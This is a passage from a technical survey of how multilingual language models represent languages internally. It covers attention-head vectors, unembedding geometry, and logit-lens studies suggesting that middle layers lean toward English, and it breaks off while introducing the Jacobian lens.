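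Sentences have many tokens, so they also had to choose where to measure. They picked the position in the correct translation where predictions from the intact and spoiled prompts differed most. The choice mattered little in Gemma 3 12B and more in smaller models.

Only five to ten heads stood out, and they were largely the same for every pair of languages. In Gemma 3 12B, the top 5% of language heads and the top 5% of translation heads had a Jaccard index of 0.13, so about 23% of the heads in each group were also in the other. That is more than the 5% expected for two random groups of this size, but the two functions are still mostly separate.

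The vectors to decode are the heads' average outputs on intact prompts. Those from language heads are *language vectors*, and those from translation heads are *equivalence vectors*. Since both come from the same kind of prompt, a difference between their token lists should reflect what the heads do. These are the top 20 tokens of each kind for English to French in Gemma 3 1B, with glosses added:

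| Vector | Group | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Equivalence | "this", "that" | Russian это and того, Hindi इस, Chinese 这 |
| | "in", "on" | Russian в and на, Arabic في, *In*, *on* |
| | Other common words | Russian не (not), с (with), за (behind, for), да (yes), а (and, but), все (all), как (as, how); *The*, twice |
| | Fragments | Arabic الع, *l* |
| Language | Whole French words | *à*, *la*, *que*, *tout*, *des*, *de*, *mais*, *qui*, *dans*, *très*, *ou*, *les*, *comme*, *au* |
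| | French word pieces | *é*, *É*, *dé*, *ré*, *mé*, *pré* |

The language vector is easy to interpret because every token in its list is a French word or part of one. The equivalence vector's list covers five scripts and includes translations, such as the words for "this" in Russian, Hindi and Chinese. But these are among the most common words in each language. A vector that simply favoured common words would also produce several versions of "this" and "in", so the list is weak evidence for a shared concept.

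The equivalence vectors also depend more on the target language than they appear to. In the same model, about two thirds of the tokens for the English-to-Chinese vector are Chinese, and most of those for the English-to-Arabic vector are Arabic.

In larger models, the equivalence lists remain mixed but lose what common meaning they had. For English to French, the 4B model's list includes *í*, *ś*, *ū*, *Pérez* and *Pokémon*. The 12B model's includes *Vegetation*, *Planting*, *Party*, *Tooth*, Greek στη ("in the"), German *Öffentlichkeit* ("the public"), Thai ของ ("of") and Japanese 砦 ("fort"). Translating every token in these lists still does not reveal a concept.

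In models with at least 1B parameters, language vectors mostly decode to the target language or its script, but not always in the same way. In the 4B model, the French list starts with *French* and includes *Quebec* and *France*. The Swahili list contains *Tanzania*, *Kenyan*, *Zambia* and *Africans*, which are English words for places and people associated with the language. A program that counts scripts would correctly classify this list as Latin, but that would not show that the vector promotes Swahili words.

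The 12B model's Swahili list is a clearer exception. It consists mainly of Indonesian or Malay, Japanese and Polish tokens, and only *kuwa* ("to be") is clearly Swahili.

### What the vectors do when added back

Lasnier and colleagues also tested the vectors by adding them to the model's hidden states while it generated text. The prompt contained only a sentence marked as a question and a space for the answer, with nothing to indicate that the task was translation.

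In Gemma 3 12B, vectors from 1% of the language heads and 1% of the translation heads matched or beat an explicit instruction to translate. The average score from English into the other languages was 34.9 BLEU. With five worked examples in the prompt, the average was 37.5, but that also includes translation into English, which is usually easier.

Using only one kind of vector worked much worse. In the published English-to-French examples, the model with equivalence vectors alone translated all five sentences accurately, but it put two into Chinese and one into Spanish. With language vectors alone, it always wrote French, but it answered two of the sentences with only *Vrai* ("true"). It translated the other three correctly, so language vectors can sometimes trigger translation too.

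With the top 1% of language heads silenced, the 12B model could no longer keep to the target language when translating from English. One output began in French, switched to Spanish for "carbon dioxide" and ended in English. When the model translated into English, quality fell, especially without the translation heads, but it still wrote English whichever heads were silenced. Lasnier and colleagues attribute this to the model's mostly English training, which made English its default.

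An equivalence vector from one language pair also worked about as well for another. The main exception was Wolof, for which the model had little training text. Consistent with this, the top translation head in the 12B model had similar average outputs for different language pairs, mostly with cosines of 0.7 to 0.9. Their cosines with the head's average output on ordinary web text were close to 0. For the top language head, high cosines were largely limited to language pairs with the same target language, apart from a few related languages such as Spanish and Portuguese.

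The similarity between equivalence vectors is good evidence that the model uses much the same signal for many languages. Some of the similarity could come from the question-and-answer format, which all the translation prompts had and the web text lacked. But format alone would hardly explain why the vectors cause accurate translation.

Vectors can steer a model effectively even when their token lists are unreadable. In Gemma 3 270M, the smallest model, the equivalence and language vectors both decode to apparent noise, such as *verticalLayout*, *strconv* and *Benutzer* (German for "user"), yet steering improved translations well beyond what the model achieved with an instruction. The two lists for French are nearly the same, which could happen if one head ranked first for both functions or if both vectors contained a large common offset.

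That was a weak baseline, because the model is too small to follow instructions reliably and scored only 12.2 BLEU even with five examples. But the vectors still had a useful effect that didn't show up in their token lists.

This is probably because the vectors act mainly through later layers. In Gemma 3 4B, which has 34 layers, the two strongest language heads for English to French are in layers 17 and 24. An equivalence vector may mainly cause later heads to carry over the content of the source sentence, and no vocabulary token stands for that.

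### Singular vectors of the unembedding matrix

The unembedding matrix can be decomposed in the same way as a head, and the result is easier to interpret because no layers come after it. If $W_U = USV^\top$, then multiplying $W_U$ by the *i*-th column of *V* gives the *i*-th column of *U*, scaled by the *i*-th singular value. Sorting the entries of a column of *U* therefore directly gives a ranked token list.

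In *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!*, Miyashita (2026) read the top 20 tokens for each of the 30 largest singular values in GPT-OSS-120B, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-1.5B. The coherence score in the table is the average cosine similarity between the unembedding rows of the 20 tokens.

| What the tokens have in common | Model | Examples | Coherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meaning: categories of things | GPT-OSS-120B | *Colours*, *Ages*, *Batteries* | 0.10 |
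| Meaning: software | GPT-OSS-120B | *Instances*, *Arguments*, *Errors* | 0.19 |
| Meaning: the writer's attitude | Gemma-2-2B | *Ironically*, *obviously*, *inevitably* | 0.28 |
| Language and grammar: French plural adjectives | Gemma-2-2B | *sauvages*, *actuels*, *religieuses* | 0.61 |
| Script: Hangul | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Korean characters | 0.62–0.66 |
| Training source: old printed books | Gemma-2-2B | *itſelf*, *myſelf* | 0.88 |

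Average cosine is highest in clusters whose tokens share a script, a language or a type of source, and lowest in those whose tokens share a meaning. A high average cosine is therefore not evidence that a list is about one concept.

The last row contains words with the long s (ſ), which English printers stopped using around 1800. Miyashita infers that Gemma's training text included many digitised old books. The tokens may instead be grouped together because they were rare. Tokens that a model almost never has to predict can end up with very similar vectors, because training pushes them all down together. Miyashita suspects that something like this happened to many little-used tokens in Qwen.

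None of the clusters described consists of a single concept and its translations. The closest is a Gemma cluster of names and places in Hebrew, Ukrainian, Spanish and Greek. Single-concept clusters are unlikely because the largest singular values belong to the directions along which the whole vocabulary varies most. Thousands of tokens differ in script, but only a few dozen relate to flowers, for example. A matrix also has at most *d* singular vectors (1,536 to 2,880 in these models), too few for most concepts to have their own, whereas the number of sparse features is not limited to *d*.

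The published code also lists only the tokens at the top end of each vector, which may explain a difference between two versions of Qwen. The top tokens of the second singular vector were brackets in the base model, but words in Turkish, Korean and English in the version trained to follow instructions. Miyashita concludes that this training had restructured part of the matrix. But if the words were already at the bottom of the base model's list, a change in the vector's sign would produce the same result. Checking the bottom of that list would show whether they were there.

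Singular vectors can also mix when their singular values are close. If two singular values are equal, rotating their vectors within the plane they span gives an equally valid decomposition, and if they are nearly equal, a tiny change in the matrix can cause a large rotation. Qwen's singular values fall only from 22.9 to 14.3 between the second and the twentieth, so many neighbouring values are close. Miyashita attributes Qwen's lists of unrelated words from different languages to broad and lightly curated training text, but some of these lists may come from mixed singular vectors.

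### Word pairs and the causal inner product

Directions built from word pairs such as *king* and *queen* avoid this problem because the researcher chooses the concept in advance. But comparing such a direction with token rows raises a difficulty that Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, point out. Take any invertible matrix *A*, and replace every row $u_t$ with $Au_t$ and every final hidden state *h* with $A^{-\top}h$. Every logit stays the same:

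$$(Au_t)\cdot(A^{-\top}h) = u_t \cdot h$$

The training objective depends only on these logits, so it cannot prefer one version to the other. Angles between rows do change, however. Suppose the difference between *king* and *queen* is (1, 0) and the difference between *king* and French *roi* is (0, 1), which makes them perpendicular. The matrix

$$A = \begin{pmatrix}1 & 1\\ 0 & 1\end{pmatrix}$$

turns them into (1, 0) and (1, 1), whose cosine is 0.71. The model makes the same predictions, but gender and language now appear to be related.

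Lists decoded from a final hidden-state direction by dot product do not have this problem, because the two changes cancel as they do for *h*. A word-pair direction is built from rows, so it changes by *A* instead of $A^{-\top}$, and its dot products with other rows are affected. The score that Marinov and colleagues used, $u_t^\top\Sigma^{-1}v$, corrects for this. When the rows change by *A*, their covariance matrix becomes $A\Sigma A^\top$, and

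$$(Au_t)^\top(A\Sigma A^\top)^{-1}(Av) = u_t^\top\Sigma^{-1}v.$$

Park and colleagues derive this score differently. They call two concepts causally separable if each can vary freely without the other. Gender and language are separable because *king*, *queen*, *roi* and *reine* cover all four combinations. English-to-French and English-to-Russian are not, because a word cannot change from English into both French and Russian at once. An inner product is causal if it makes separable concepts perpendicular.

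To find a suitable inner product, they assume that for a word drawn at random from the vocabulary, knowing its value for one concept doesn't help predict its value for the other. For instance, knowing that a word is French should not help anyone guess whether it refers to a man or a woman. Under this assumption, $\Sigma^{-1}$ gives such an inner product.

Park and colleagues also prove that a causal inner product converts a word-pair direction into a steering direction for hidden states. With the inner product they chose, this steering direction is $\Sigma^{-1}v$. Ranking tokens by the causal inner product is therefore the same as applying the usual decoding procedure to $\Sigma^{-1}v$ instead of *v*.

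Marinov and colleagues applied this to contrasts between eight Germanic and Romance languages in Qwen3-4B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B. To check that the directions generalise, they first compared each translation pair with a direction estimated from the other pairs. The directions generalised clearly for most contrasts, such as English and French, but the signal was weaker for Dutch and Swedish.

Directions between languages were mostly close to perpendicular when the pairs had no language in common, but those for related languages overlapped. For instance, the direction from Italian to Portuguese partly separated French from Spanish Wikipedia text, although it was built from neither language. Adding a language direction to the hidden state shifted the odds between translations the expected way, but gave only limited control over the text the model then wrote.

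The near-perpendicular results are weaker evidence than they seem. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* repeated earlier experiments that also used $\Sigma^{-1}$, but with concepts that should not have passed the test for perpendicularity. Joy and sadness came out perpendicular, although one would expect opposites to point in opposing directions. Made-up categories of unrelated words like "toaster", "penguin" and "jelly" also came out perpendicular, as did concepts in a random, untrained unembedding matrix. Most directions in a high-dimensional space are nearly perpendicular anyway, and correcting for covariance strengthens the effect.

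The overlaps are therefore more informative than the right angles. Marinov and colleagues recognise this and base their argument on the overlaps, which follow known relationships between languages. But all eight languages use the Latin alphabet, so the results can't show whether a difference in script would add to the separation.

### How a direction picks up the language of its examples

If all the word pairs come from one language, subtraction should cancel that language. It does so only if both words in each pair belong to the language to the same degree. *Actor* and *actress* do not, because *actor* is also a Spanish word and the model has a single row for both uses. Suppose that *a* stands for acting, *g* for female as opposed to male, *e* for English and *s* for Spanish, all perpendicular and of length 1:

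- actor = *a* − *g* + 0.5*e* + 0.5*s*
- actress = *a* + *g* + *e*

The difference is 2*g* + 0.5*e* − 0.5*s*, so a direction meant for gender also points towards English and away from Spanish. The Spanish pair *actor* and *actriz* has the opposite bias, and averaging the two pairs leaves only 2*g*. The effect on four other words, whose remaining meaning is perpendicular to all of this, is easy to compute:

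| Direction | queen (*g* + *e*) | reina (*g* + *s*) | table (*e*) | mesa (*s*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English pair only | 2.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Average of both pairs | 2.0 | 2.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

(*Reina* is Spanish for "queen" and *mesa* for "table".) With only the English pair, every English word gains half a point and every Spanish word loses half a point. In a real vocabulary, that could be enough to push translations out of the top 20. More English pairs would help if their biases varied, but not if the masculine word were usually the one that other languages also use. Multiplying by $\Sigma^{-1}$ would not fix this either, because it reweights the unwanted components without removing them.

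Marinov and colleagues report related problems in real models. French *est* and *bas* are also pieces of unrelated words, so their rows mix several uses, and filtering out words with more than one token does not help. The paper's contrasts with German also overlap with a direction for capital letters, probably because German capitalises all nouns. A direction meant for German therefore also includes capitalisation, much as the gender direction in the example includes English.

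## Reading intermediate layers: the evidence for an English-leaning space

Researchers can apply the same decoding procedure to the hidden state for a single prompt after every layer to see how the token ranking changes on the way to the output. In many models, English words rank highest in the middle layers even when neither the prompt nor the answer is in English. This is the main evidence for an English-leaning space.

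### The logit lens

Let $h_\ell$ be the hidden state after layer $\ell$, and let $N$ be the model's final normalisation. The logit lens gives token *t* the probability

$$P_\ell(t) = \frac{e^{\,u_t \cdot N(h_\ell)}}{\sum_s e^{\,u_s \cdot N(h_\ell)}}$$

This is the ordinary output step with the remaining layers skipped. It can give sensible results before the final layer because each later layer only adds to the hidden state. But $h_\ell$ also holds information for later layers that corresponds to no token. Any part of this information that is nearly perpendicular to the token rows barely affects the logits, so the lens misses it.

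Training also doesn't force the middle layers to use the same format as the last one. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) found that the logit lens gave implausible predictions for BLOOM and GPT-Neo. The tuned lens therefore applies a fitted map to the hidden state before decoding it.

### English before Chinese in Llama 2

Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues, in *Do Llamas Work in English?*, asked whether a model trained mostly on English uses English internally when it reads and writes other languages. They studied the 7B, 13B and 70B versions of Meta's open-weight Llama 2, whose two trillion training tokens were 89.7% English. Only 0.13% were Chinese, but that is still 2.6 billion tokens.

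"Do Llamas Work in English?" uses the plain logit lens because a tuned lens is trained to reproduce the model's final prediction. If a middle layer represented "flower" before the model wrote 花, a tuned lens could learn to convert "flower" to 花 and so hide the English word.

They also needed prompts whose next token was obvious and belonged to only one language, which ruled out tokens like *an*, a word in both English and French. They designed three tasks, shown here for Chinese:

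- **Translation:** four French words with their Chinese translations, such as *neige* and 雪 ("snow"), then *fleur* with the translation left blank.
- **Repetition:** four Chinese words, each written twice, then 花 written once.
- **Cloze:** two Chinese sentences that each have a missing word and supply the answer, then a third without its answer, such as a description of something people give as a gift and find in gardens.

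With the *fleur* prompt, the 7B model's top token is "flower" at intermediate layers and 花 at the last layer. To see whether this was typical, the researchers searched the vocabulary for single-token Chinese words with single-token English translations. The repetition and cloze tasks used 139 of these words, mostly nouns. For each prompt, they tracked the probability of the correct Chinese word and its English equivalent across the layers.

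On translation and cloze prompts, all three model sizes showed the same pattern. Neither word had any noticeable probability in the first half of the layers. English then rose sharply and declined, and Chinese overtook it near the end. In the 70B model, which has 80 layers, translation into Chinese went through three phases:

| Layers | Entropy of the prediction | Token energy | Leading word |
|---|---|---|---|
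| 1–40 | about 14 bits | about 20% | neither |
| 41–70 | 1–2 bits | about 20% | English |
| 71–80 | low | rises to 30% | Chinese |

Entropy measures how spread out a prediction is. A uniform prediction over Llama 2's 32,000 tokens would have an entropy of about 15 bits. A prediction with 14 bits of entropy is as uncertain as an even choice among about 16,000 tokens, and one with 1 to 2 bits is as uncertain as an even choice among two to four.

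### Token energy

Token energy measures how much of a hidden state bears on the next token at all. Wendler and colleagues defined it as

$$E(h) = \sqrt{\frac{\text{mean of } \cos^2(u_t, h) \text{ over all tokens } t}{\text{mean of } \cos^2(u_s, u_t) \text{ over all pairs of tokens}}}$$

The numerator measures how strongly *h* lines up with the token rows overall. Squaring makes positive and negative alignment count equally, since both affect the prediction. The denominator measures how strongly the token rows line up with each other. At 100%, a hidden state would line up with the token rows as strongly as a typical token's row does.

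In the 70B model, token energy stayed near 20% until about layer 70, then rose to 30% just as Chinese overtook English. Because token energy involves a square root, this means the mean squared cosine more than doubled, from 4% to 9% of the value for a typical token.

### Translation into English, or concepts that lie near English?

The model might translate *fleur* into "flower" and then into 花, or its middle layers might hold a language-neutral concept that lies nearer to "flower" than to 花.

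Wendler and colleagues preferred the second explanation, mainly because of the token energy. If the model chose an English word and then translated it, the hidden state should resemble an output token while English is the most probable language. But token energy stays low throughout the English phase and rises only when the model switches to Chinese. They infer that the middle layers represent concepts, along with information about the context and the target language, and that the last layers remove whatever isn't needed to predict the next token. On this account, the model passes through concepts that lean toward English, rather than choosing an English word and translating it.

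It may seem odd that a hidden state so far from the token rows can give such a confident prediction. The reason is scale. In the 70B model, normalised hidden states have a length of about 90 and token rows a length of about 1.52, so a logit is roughly 137 times the cosine. Take the earlier toy example, where "flower" has a concept component of 0.8 and 花 one of 0.6. Suppose the hidden state has a cosine of only 0.2 with the concept direction *c*, and the rest of it is perpendicular to every token:

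| Token | Cosine with the hidden state | Logit |
|---|---|---|
| flower | 0.16 | 21.9 |
| 花 | 0.12 | 16.4 |
| table | 0.00 | 0.0 |

"Flower" is then about 240 times as likely as 花, although the hidden state has no English component, so a small difference in angle is enough to make a middle layer look entirely English.

This shows that the concept explanation is possible, but low token energy doesn't prove it, because a hidden state could instead contain the English word "flower" along with a lot of other information. One of the study's results slightly supports this alternative. Wendler and colleagues drew a map of tokens and hidden states in which a short distance meant a high probability. On German-to-Chinese prompts, the hidden states passed through a cluster of English tokens before they reached a cluster of Chinese ones. Wendler and colleagues took the clusters to mean that a hidden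 state favours a whole language as well as the correct word. In the toy example, a pure concept direction favours "flower" but not unrelated English words such as "table", so the real hidden states probably have some general English component too. Measuring how much the model relies on that component requires interventions, which a later section covers.

### How word choice and tokenisation affect the result

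The selection of words gave English an advantage. Every English word in the test had its own token, but many of the translations did not. In the repetition task, the share of single-token words was 100% for Chinese, 55% for French, 43% for German and only 13% for Russian. All the words that start with a fragment share its row, so that row probably can't lie as close to one concept as the row for a whole word.

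When a word had several tokens, Wendler and colleagues added up the probabilities of every token that could begin it. For "flower" these include *f*, *fl* and *flow*. To avoid counting the same token for both languages, they dropped translations that began with the same token as the English word, such as *photographier* for "photograph". This left them with the French and German words that look least like English.

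Chinese was an exception in the repetition task. It rose together with English, whereas English came first for French, German and Russian. Wendler and colleagues suggest that the detour through English is weaker when a language has its own tokens for the words, but their Estonian results don't fit this well. Only one of 99 Estonian words was a single token, yet Estonian also overtook English in the intermediate layers of the repetition task. In translation into Estonian, English led as usual. A model may need less access to meaning when it only has to copy a word, which would explain the results for both languages without reference to tokens.

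The graphs also show only two languages at a time. If a Japanese or German word had briefly been the most probable in the middle layers during a translation from French to Chinese, these measurements would not have shown it.

### Nouns and verbs more than function words

Schut, Gal and Farquhar (2025) went beyond the narrow test of single nouns in fixed prompts. In *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?*, they applied the logit lens while models wrote open-ended sentences in French, German, Dutch and Mandarin. When Llama-3.1-70B continued a French sentence about a boat, "water", "lake" and "sun" appeared in its intermediate layers before it wrote *eau*, *lac* and *soleil*. No English equivalents appeared before the function words *du* and *le*.

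They then collected 720 generated sentences from each of four models and counted how often a word's English equivalent appeared in the intermediate layers. These are the results for Mandarin:

| Model | Languages in its stated training mix | Words that appeared in English |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-27B | 1 | 71% |
| Mixtral-8x22B | 5 | 69% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 8 | 55% |
| Aya-23-35B | 23 | 41% |

The Mandarin figures are the easiest to interpret because no Mandarin word looks like its English equivalent. In Dutch, *water* is spelled as it is in English, so it counts as English whether or not the model used English as an intermediate step. The measure also records only that the English word appeared, so it doesn't show in how many layers that word ranked highest, or whether the Mandarin word appeared too.

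Nouns and verbs often appeared in English in the intermediate layers, but in Llama and Aya, prepositions and articles rarely did. This makes sense if the middle layers hold concepts, since the French *du* stands for a grammatical relation that English expresses differently or not at all. It also limits the evidence for an English-leaning space, because function words like these make up much of any text.

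English appeared less in models that officially cover more languages. But Llama and Mixtral both had plenty of French and German in training, and they still averaged 55% and 68% respectively over the four languages. Schut and colleagues suggest that smaller models may rely more on English. Size can't be the whole explanation, since Aya showed less English than Llama despite having half as many parameters.

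They also go further than Wendler and colleagues, concluding that models make key decisions in an English-centred space. That conclusion rests partly on steering experiments. The logit-lens counts alone fit either explanation.

### Models trained mainly on other languages

If English leads only because it dominated training, a model trained on another language should lean towards that language instead. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *What Language Do Non-English-Centric Large Language Models Think in?*, tested this with models for Japanese, Chinese, French and Arabic. For each language they compared a model that developers had first trained mostly on English and then on the other language with one trained on a substantial mix of both from the start. The Japanese models show the contrast best:

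| Model | Training text | Intermediate layers on a Japanese cloze task |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 89.7% English, 0.1% Japanese | English |
| Swallow | Llama 2, then 90% Japanese and 10% English | English and Japanese |
| LLM-jp-3 | 45.8% English, 48.6% Japanese | mostly Japanese |

In most of the models later trained in a second language, that language appeared in early layers, but English still led overall. The models trained on a mix of languages from the start mainly used their own language from early layers onwards. The French model Lucie, however, sometimes favoured English, probably because some of the English test words are also French words.

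Zhong and colleagues also tested the models on translation between languages they had not specialised in. Given French *préparation* to translate into Chinese, Llama 2 produced the English fragment *prepar* at intermediate layers. LLM-jp-3 produced the Japanese word 準備 before the Chinese 准备, so Japanese served as the intermediate language, as English does in Llama 2.

The leading language also depended on the languages in the prompt. In LLM-jp-3 and the Chinese-English model Baichuan2, the probability of a language similar to the source tended to rise first, then that of one similar to the target, and finally that of the target itself. The curves for the Japanese models start at layer 15 of 40 and show an order, but no sharp boundaries between phases. *Beyond English-Centric LLMs* (Zhong, Cheng and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the work, reported one result that does not fit this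 pattern. When Swallow translated between French and Chinese, Japanese was more probable in the intermediate layers when the target was French than when it was Chinese.

These studies avoided the most obvious source of error by choosing Chinese and Japanese words written with different characters. They also scored whole words by taking the first token's probability at a given layer, feeding that token into the model, taking the next token's probability at the same layer, and multiplying the results. This is more precise than matching only the first token, but each extra token lowers the product, so single-token words have an advantage.

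The Japanese models differ from Llama 2 in vocabulary as well as training text. The 2024 version lists 32,000 tokens for Llama 2, 43,176 for Swallow and 96,867 for LLM-jp. Japanese may therefore appear partly because these models' vocabularies contain more whole Japanese words that the lens can return. Separating the two causes would require models with the same vocabulary but different training text.

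Zhong and colleagues also asked 49 questions whose answers depend on the country, such as the official language of "our country". When Llama 2 was asked this in Japanese, its intermediate layers favoured "English", "Japanese" briefly gained probability, and the model finally gave the Japanese word for "English", which is wrong. Swallow and LLM-jp-3 shifted towards the right answer much earlier. The two answers differ in content, so the lens shows more than a choice of wording here. But Llama 2 may associate "our country" with the United States, which a model could do without representing anything in English words.

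### Aya-23: English with other languages beside it

Aya-23 is a useful test because its developers trained it on 23 languages instead of one or two. In *What Language(s) Does Aya-23 Think In?*, Trinley, Nakai and colleagues (2025) followed the answer word in 13 languages at once, across 54 translation tasks. They included synonyms and ignored probabilities below 0.1.

In translation from English to Chinese, Aya-23-8B showed several languages in layers 20 to 27 of 32. English was the strongest, but Japanese also appeared, though it was neither the source nor the target language. Llama 3.1-8B showed almost only English until Chinese appeared in the final layers. Chinese-LLaMA-2-7B, a version of Llama 2 trained further on Chinese, showed Chinese through most of its layers.

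Balanced training thus seems to weaken English's lead without removing it. The Japanese result is less certain than the one for LLM-jp-3, because Trinley and colleagues acknowledge that some Japanese and Chinese answers in their data probably overlap. Chinese was the target language, and a shared character would count for both languages.

A language's probability depended more on whether it was the output language than on whether it was the input language. The effect of being the output language was significant for 12 of the 13 languages, and the effect of being the input language was significant for seven. A logit-lens list therefore depends heavily on the task in the prompt, even in the middle layers.

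### LinguaMap: whole answers instead of known words

Studies that track a known answer can miss anything else the model represents. Tamo, Carlander-Reuterfelt and colleagues (*LINGUAMAP*, 2026) instead took the top token at every layer for each position in a generated answer. They joined these tokens into words, ran a language identifier on the words, and averaged the results to get each language's share at each layer. The prompts were exam questions in Spanish, French, Arabic, Hindi and Japanese.

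The three models gave quite different results:

| Model | Language that leads in the middle layers | Later layers |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-32B | English | the prompt's language rises only after layer 55 |
| Qwen-3-8B | English | only French partly recovers, after layer 25 |
| Bloom-7.1B | mixed, with English below 0.1 | the prompt's language recovers after layer 20 |

Some of the English in Qwen-3-32B's intermediate layers probably appears simply because the model was answering in English. On these exam questions, it answered in the prompt's language only 45% of the time, even with English prompts included in the average, so many of the answers behind the measurements may have been in English. Earlier studies avoided this problem because their prompts had a correct answer in a known language.

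BLOOM's results are harder to trust. Japanese had a high share in the first ten layers, although BLOOM's vocabulary was not designed to cover it. This is probably because an early hidden state still resembles the token the model has just written, so the lens returns that token instead of a prediction. Results also varied widely between words, and the logit lens had already proved unreliable for BLOOM in the tuned-lens study.

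Tamo and colleagues also compared English prompts with their translations without decoding any tokens, by measuring the cosine similarity between hidden states averaged over each prompt. In Bloom's middle layers, the cosine was 0.97 to 0.99. In Qwen-3-32B, between layers 6 and 55, it was near 0.99 for Spanish and French, 0.95 to 0.97 for Arabic and Japanese, and just under 0.9 for Hindi. The two models look equally multilingual by this measure, but the lens shows English leading in only one of them, so a shared space does not have to decode to English. The cosines may overstate the similarity, though, because hidden states share a large common offset and even unrelated prompts might score high.

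The study also tested which layers control the output language. With instructions in English and a question in another language, Qwen-3-32B answered in the intended language only 8% of the time. Fine-tuning just its last two layers raised this to over 99% and increased accuracy from 61% to 74%. Fine-tuning the same number of parameters in randomly chosen layers also fixed the language but reduced accuracy to under 2%. So the last layers are enough to control the output language, even if the middle layers keep decoding to English. Tamo and colleagues also point out that the middle layers looked the same after fine-tuning, but this was guaranteed for any given text because all the earlier layers were frozen.

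English-leaning readings also appear in reasoning models. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners*, found that predictions inside these models develop in much the same way across languages and broadly align with English. *The Emergence of Abstract Thought in Large Language Models Beyond Any Language* instead emphasises a small core of parameters that is not specific to any language. These findings are compatible, because parameters used for every language could still produce hidden states that lie nearest to English tokens.

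### Romanised words before the native script

Besides English, romanised forms, meaning words from other scripts spelled in Latin letters, can also appear at intermediate layers. In *RomanLens*, Saji, Husain and colleagues (2025) report that when Llama 2 7B translated French *porte* ("door") into Hindi, pieces of *darwaza*, such as *w*, *aza* and *j*, appeared on and off in layers 20 to 29 before the Devanagari characters did.

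A reader with only an English dictionary can easily mistake such pieces for noise or for English. When Llama 2 13B had to write the word for "flower" in romanised Malayalam, the lens showed *push*, which is the start of *pushpam*, and *poo*, which is a complete word. Both *pushpam* and *poo* mean "flower".

To measure how common this was, Saji and colleagues romanised each correct answer and checked whether any matching piece had a probability above 0.1 in the last ten layers. They counted different pieces depending on the position:

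- At the first token of the answer, they counted the full romanised word and its beginnings.
- At middle tokens, they counted any part of the word.
- At the last token, they counted the full word and its endings.

Romanised pieces appeared for Hindi, Gujarati, Tamil, Telugu, Malayalam and Georgian, but not for Chinese. The paper suggests that Chinese differs because its characters do not spell out sounds and because the models saw more Chinese in training.

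The effect was much stronger late in a word. In Gemma 2 9B, averaged over words at each layer, romanised pieces passed the threshold in at most about 1% of cases at the first token and in up to about 20% at the last token for most languages. By the last token, the model has already written most of the word, so few options remain for the rest. A concept direction is more like the first-token case because no part of a word is fixed yet. If the same pattern holds, romanised forms should be rare among its nearest tokens.

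Saji and colleagues describe romanisation as a bridge between concepts and native script. These percentages suggest that models use any such bridge only some of the time. A one-letter match such as *j* is also weak evidence, and a comparison with pieces of unrelated romanised words would show how many matches occur by chance.

A simpler explanation may be that tokens for the same syllable in two scripts can have similar vectors, as the earlier work on Hindi and Gujarati found. If the row for Latin *j* lies near the row for Devanagari ज, a hidden state moving towards ज could decode to *j* without an intermediate romanisation step. The same ambiguity arises with "flower" and 花, though those tokens share a meaning rather than a sound.

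In Gemma 2 9B, answers in Malayalam and Tamil script emerged from about layer 40 of 42. When the prompt asked for a romanised answer, it emerged one or two layers earlier. English led before that in both cases. The vocabulary may partly explain why romanised answers emerged earlier. The method adds up the probabilities of all tokens that could begin the answer, and the vocabulary probably contains more tokens that could begin a romanised word than tokens in either native script.

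### Units that respond to a script

If romanised and native text led to the same internal processing, the same parts of the model should respond to both. Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure*, tested this in Llama and Gemma models with 1 to 9 billion parameters. They looked for neurons and sparse-autoencoder features that are active mainly for one language. If $p_L$ is how often a unit is active on text in language *L*, its selectivity follows from the entropy

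$$H = -\sum_L q_L \log q_L, \qquad q_L = \frac{p_L}{\sum_K p_K}$$

A unit active for only one language has zero entropy, and one equally active for all languages has maximum entropy. Units with low entropy and a clear leading language were selected, first using sentences in the native script and then using romanised versions of the same sentences.

The two sets of units overlapped little, with a Jaccard index typically below 0.3, and the overlap between romanised text and English was close to zero. Even removing accents and other marks from romanised Hindi changed most of the selected units. Shuffling the words within each sentence had much less effect, with an overlap often above 0.7 for languages with distinctive scripts, such as Chinese, Japanese and Thai. The units therefore seem to respond more to characters and word pieces than to grammar.

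Verma and colleagues call the sets for native and romanised text nearly disjoint, which is somewhat too strong at the upper end of the overlap, where a Jaccard index of 0.3 means that two sets of equal size share about 46% of their units. The larger models translated romanised text fairly well and still showed the same separation, so a failure to understand it does not fully explain the pattern.

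A model can have separate units for each script and still share a concept between them, so this result is compatible with *RomanLens*. Saji and colleagues found that hidden states from romanised words carried a concept into another prompt about as well as hidden states from native-script words, which suggests that both spellings lead to the same representation of meaning. Verma and colleagues deliberately selected units that distinguish between languages. Units that respond equally to "flower", 花 and *pushpam* would have high entropy, so their method would leave them out.

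Sorting the lens's tokens by script would group the romanised Hindi *darwaza* with "door" as Latin, yet romanised Hindi activates almost none of the units that mark English text. Latin letters at an intermediate layer are therefore poor evidence of an English-leaning space until someone has checked which language the tokens are in.

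## Whether the language of a token list comes from the model or from the reading method

Most of the evidence for an English-leaning space comes from the plain logit lens, which uses only the model's own output step. Many researchers now add a map before that step, because hidden states in earlier layers aren't in the format that the last layer produces. They estimate this map from a sample of text, so English words in the resulting token list could come from the model or from the language of that sample.

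### The tuned lens and the Jacobian lens

A fitted lens replaces all the layers after layer $\ell$ with a single map. The tuned lens learns a matrix $A_\ell$ and a fixed vector $b_\ell$ for each layer, and gives the token probabilities

$$P_\ell^{\text{tuned}} = \text{softmax}\big(W_U\,N(A_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell)\big)$$

Training adjusts $A_\ell$ and $b_\ell$ until these probabilities are as close as possible to the model's final predictions on the sample text.

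Researchers at Anthropic introduced the Jacobian lens, which doesn't try to match the final prediction. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, describe how to compute it:

1. Run the model on a text and choose a position *t* and a layer $\ell$.
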